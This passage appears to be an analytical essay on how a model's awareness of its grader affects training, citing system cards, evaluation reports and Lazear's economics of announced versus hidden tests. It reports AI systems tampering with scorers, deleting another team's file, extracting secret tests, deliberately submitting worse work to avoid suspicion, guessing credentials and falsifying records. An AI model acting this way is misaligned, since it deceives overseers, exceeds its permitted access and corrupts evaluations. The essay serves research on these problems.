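Reasoning about a grader need not change what a model does. In one scenario, the model filled in a private survey about upgrades it would like and then had to give a copy to a safety board. It reasoned about oversight more as training went on, but was about as likely to misbehave at the end as at the start. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses an automated judge to record separately whether the reasoning mentions a grader and whether it gives the grader as a reason for answering.

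A model can also take its grader into account without writing anything about it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 looked for this in the activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it works. A tool translated the activations at 50 random points in each coding transcript into short descriptions, which another model then judged. Because the tool can produce false descriptions, the researchers checked it against a simpler measure, which compared the activations with those produced by sentences about grading.

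The researchers found that awareness of the grader was common in some training environments and grew during training, but it almost never appeared in the model's text. Most of it was passive, as if the model noted that someone would grade the work, but in some cases the model seemed to be working out how to satisfy the grader.

Anthropic then suppressed the activity associated with grading. The model less often flagged small decisions as judgment calls, advertised its own good conduct or said it was following instructions. Its training score also fell. So the representation affected behaviour, but mainly how the model presented its work, and users may not value the habits it supported.

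The same study also supports the habit view. When Anthropic edited training prompts to look more like ordinary use, the three habits became rarer, but awareness of the grader fell only modestly. So other features of the prompts must also have been triggering the habits. Anthropic tested a different version of the model from the one it released, so the sizes of these changes may not carry over.

### What cheating can and cannot show

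Cheating is easier to count than awareness but harder to interpret. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. In it, Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

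Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, crosses a boundary, or reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. The agent could have done this without any idea of a score. A low cheating rate is just as ambiguous, since a model may avoid cheating because it aims at the task or because it expects the grader to penalise cheating.

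The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion from its tests of hacking skill. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to cheat on some tasks, and that more capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often. The models often wrote no reasoning about the cheating. When AISI asked them about it afterwards, they said it was wrong less than half the time.

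Some cheating does suggest that the model represents the scorer. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a secret set of tests. They also cite an early Claude Mythos model that had obtained the correct answers without permission but deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A simple habit of doing whatever scored well would not lead a model to lower its own score.

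Habits can spread widely without the model representing the score. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, some training environments accidentally rewarded the model for guessing passwords and other credentials. The model then behaved similarly in environments that had not rewarded guessing. It may have learned that graders accept guessing, or just that guessing gets past a login screen.

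Earlier work at Anthropic suggests that the model's understanding of the situation also matters. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) showed that a model rewarded for cheating on its training tasks can start misbehaving in unrelated ones. Højmark and colleagues note that developers can partly prevent this by telling the model during training that the cheating is acceptable. The cheating and its score are the same whether or not the model is told this, so the score alone does not determine what the model learns. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found no misbehaviour when they gave the late version of o3 two of the tests from the Anthropic work.

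### Announced and hidden tests

Whether a model should know its score resembles an older question about schools. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) asks when a teacher should announce exactly what a test will cover. Suppose a course has 100 items, the test covers 20 of them, and a student loses 10 points for each tested item they have not learned. Learning an item takes some effort, which we can measure in the same points.

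If the teacher hides the selection, each item has a one-in-five chance of being on the test, so a student loses 2 points on average for each item left unlearned. A student who can learn an item with effort worth 1 point therefore learns all 100. If the teacher announces the selection, the same student learns only the 20 tested items. A student who needs effort worth 5 points per item learns nothing if the selection is hidden, but learns the 20 tested items if it is announced.

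| Effort per item | Items learned if the selection is hidden | Items learned if it is announced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 |
| 5 | 0 | 20 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 |

In general, let q be the share of items on the test, K the penalty and c the effort per item. Hiding which items are on the test leads to more learning if c is below qK, and announcing them leads to more if c is between qK and K. Above K, the student learns nothing either way. In a class where some students need 1 unit of effort per item and the rest need 5, hiding the selection produces more learning overall if more than a fifth of the students are in the first group.

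In an earlier version, *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2004) makes the same point about police on the roads. If there are too few police to deter speeding everywhere, announcing where they are will at least slow drivers in those places.

Knowing what the test covers never hurts the student. With a cost of 1, the student's total loss falls from 100 points to 20, and with a cost of 5 it falls from 200 to 100. It can hurt only the teacher, who wants the student to know the whole course, while the test covers a fifth of it. If the test covered everything, announcing its contents would make no difference. Knowing a score therefore does harm only where the score fails to measure everything its owner wants, as a written reward often does.

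### From students to models

Lazear's student weighs the odds and decides what to learn, whereas a model in training has its weights changed by the training method without deciding anything. Suppose the 100 items are separate skills. If the developer scores a random 20 in each round, training strengthens all 100, each in about a fifth of the rounds. If the developer always scores the same 20, training strengthens only those, even if the model has no concept of a test. For a model that only forms habits, the result therefore depends on whether the selection varies, regardless of whether anyone announces it.

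The case of the costly student also has a rough counterpart in language models. If a task is so hard that the model almost never scores, training has little successful behavior to strengthen, as with the Minecraft assistant that learned to do almost nothing. The model may then learn more from a narrower target that it can sometimes hit.

Lazear's analysis applies more directly to a model that already represents its grader, but such a model may not need an announcement. Unit tests in a coding task strongly hint at what will count, and versions of o3 searched for the grading script. Lazear's student has no way to look, but in the example a stolen list of the tested items would be worth 80 points to the student with a cost of 1 and 100 points to the one with a cost of 5. Hiding a test from a capable model therefore gives it a reason to look for the test, so a developer who relies on secrecy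 must also keep the model from finding it.

Students also keep what they have learned after the test, whereas a model might behave well only when it expects to be graded, like a driver who obeys the speed limit only where he knows there are police. Developers therefore have a reason to make tests indistinguishable from ordinary use, which is difficult. When Anthropic built test scenarios for Mythos 5 from real coding sessions, the model showed fewer signs of suspecting a test than it did in invented scenarios, but by two of three measures it still showed more than in real use.

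Not knowing the score protects a model only partly, because a flawed score can still produce bad habits, as the guessed passwords show. It is also hard to train a model to stop aiming at its grader. Wherever the grader rewards what the developer intended, a model that aims at the grader gives the same answers as one that aims at the intended result. Both get the same scores, so training does not favour either.

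Punishing bad behaviour may only teach a model more about what the grader checks. After OpenAI finished training o3, including work on alignment, the model falsified records in 0.7 percent of runs in one scenario, down from 95.2 percent. Its reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had stopped reasoning this way or had only stopped writing it down.
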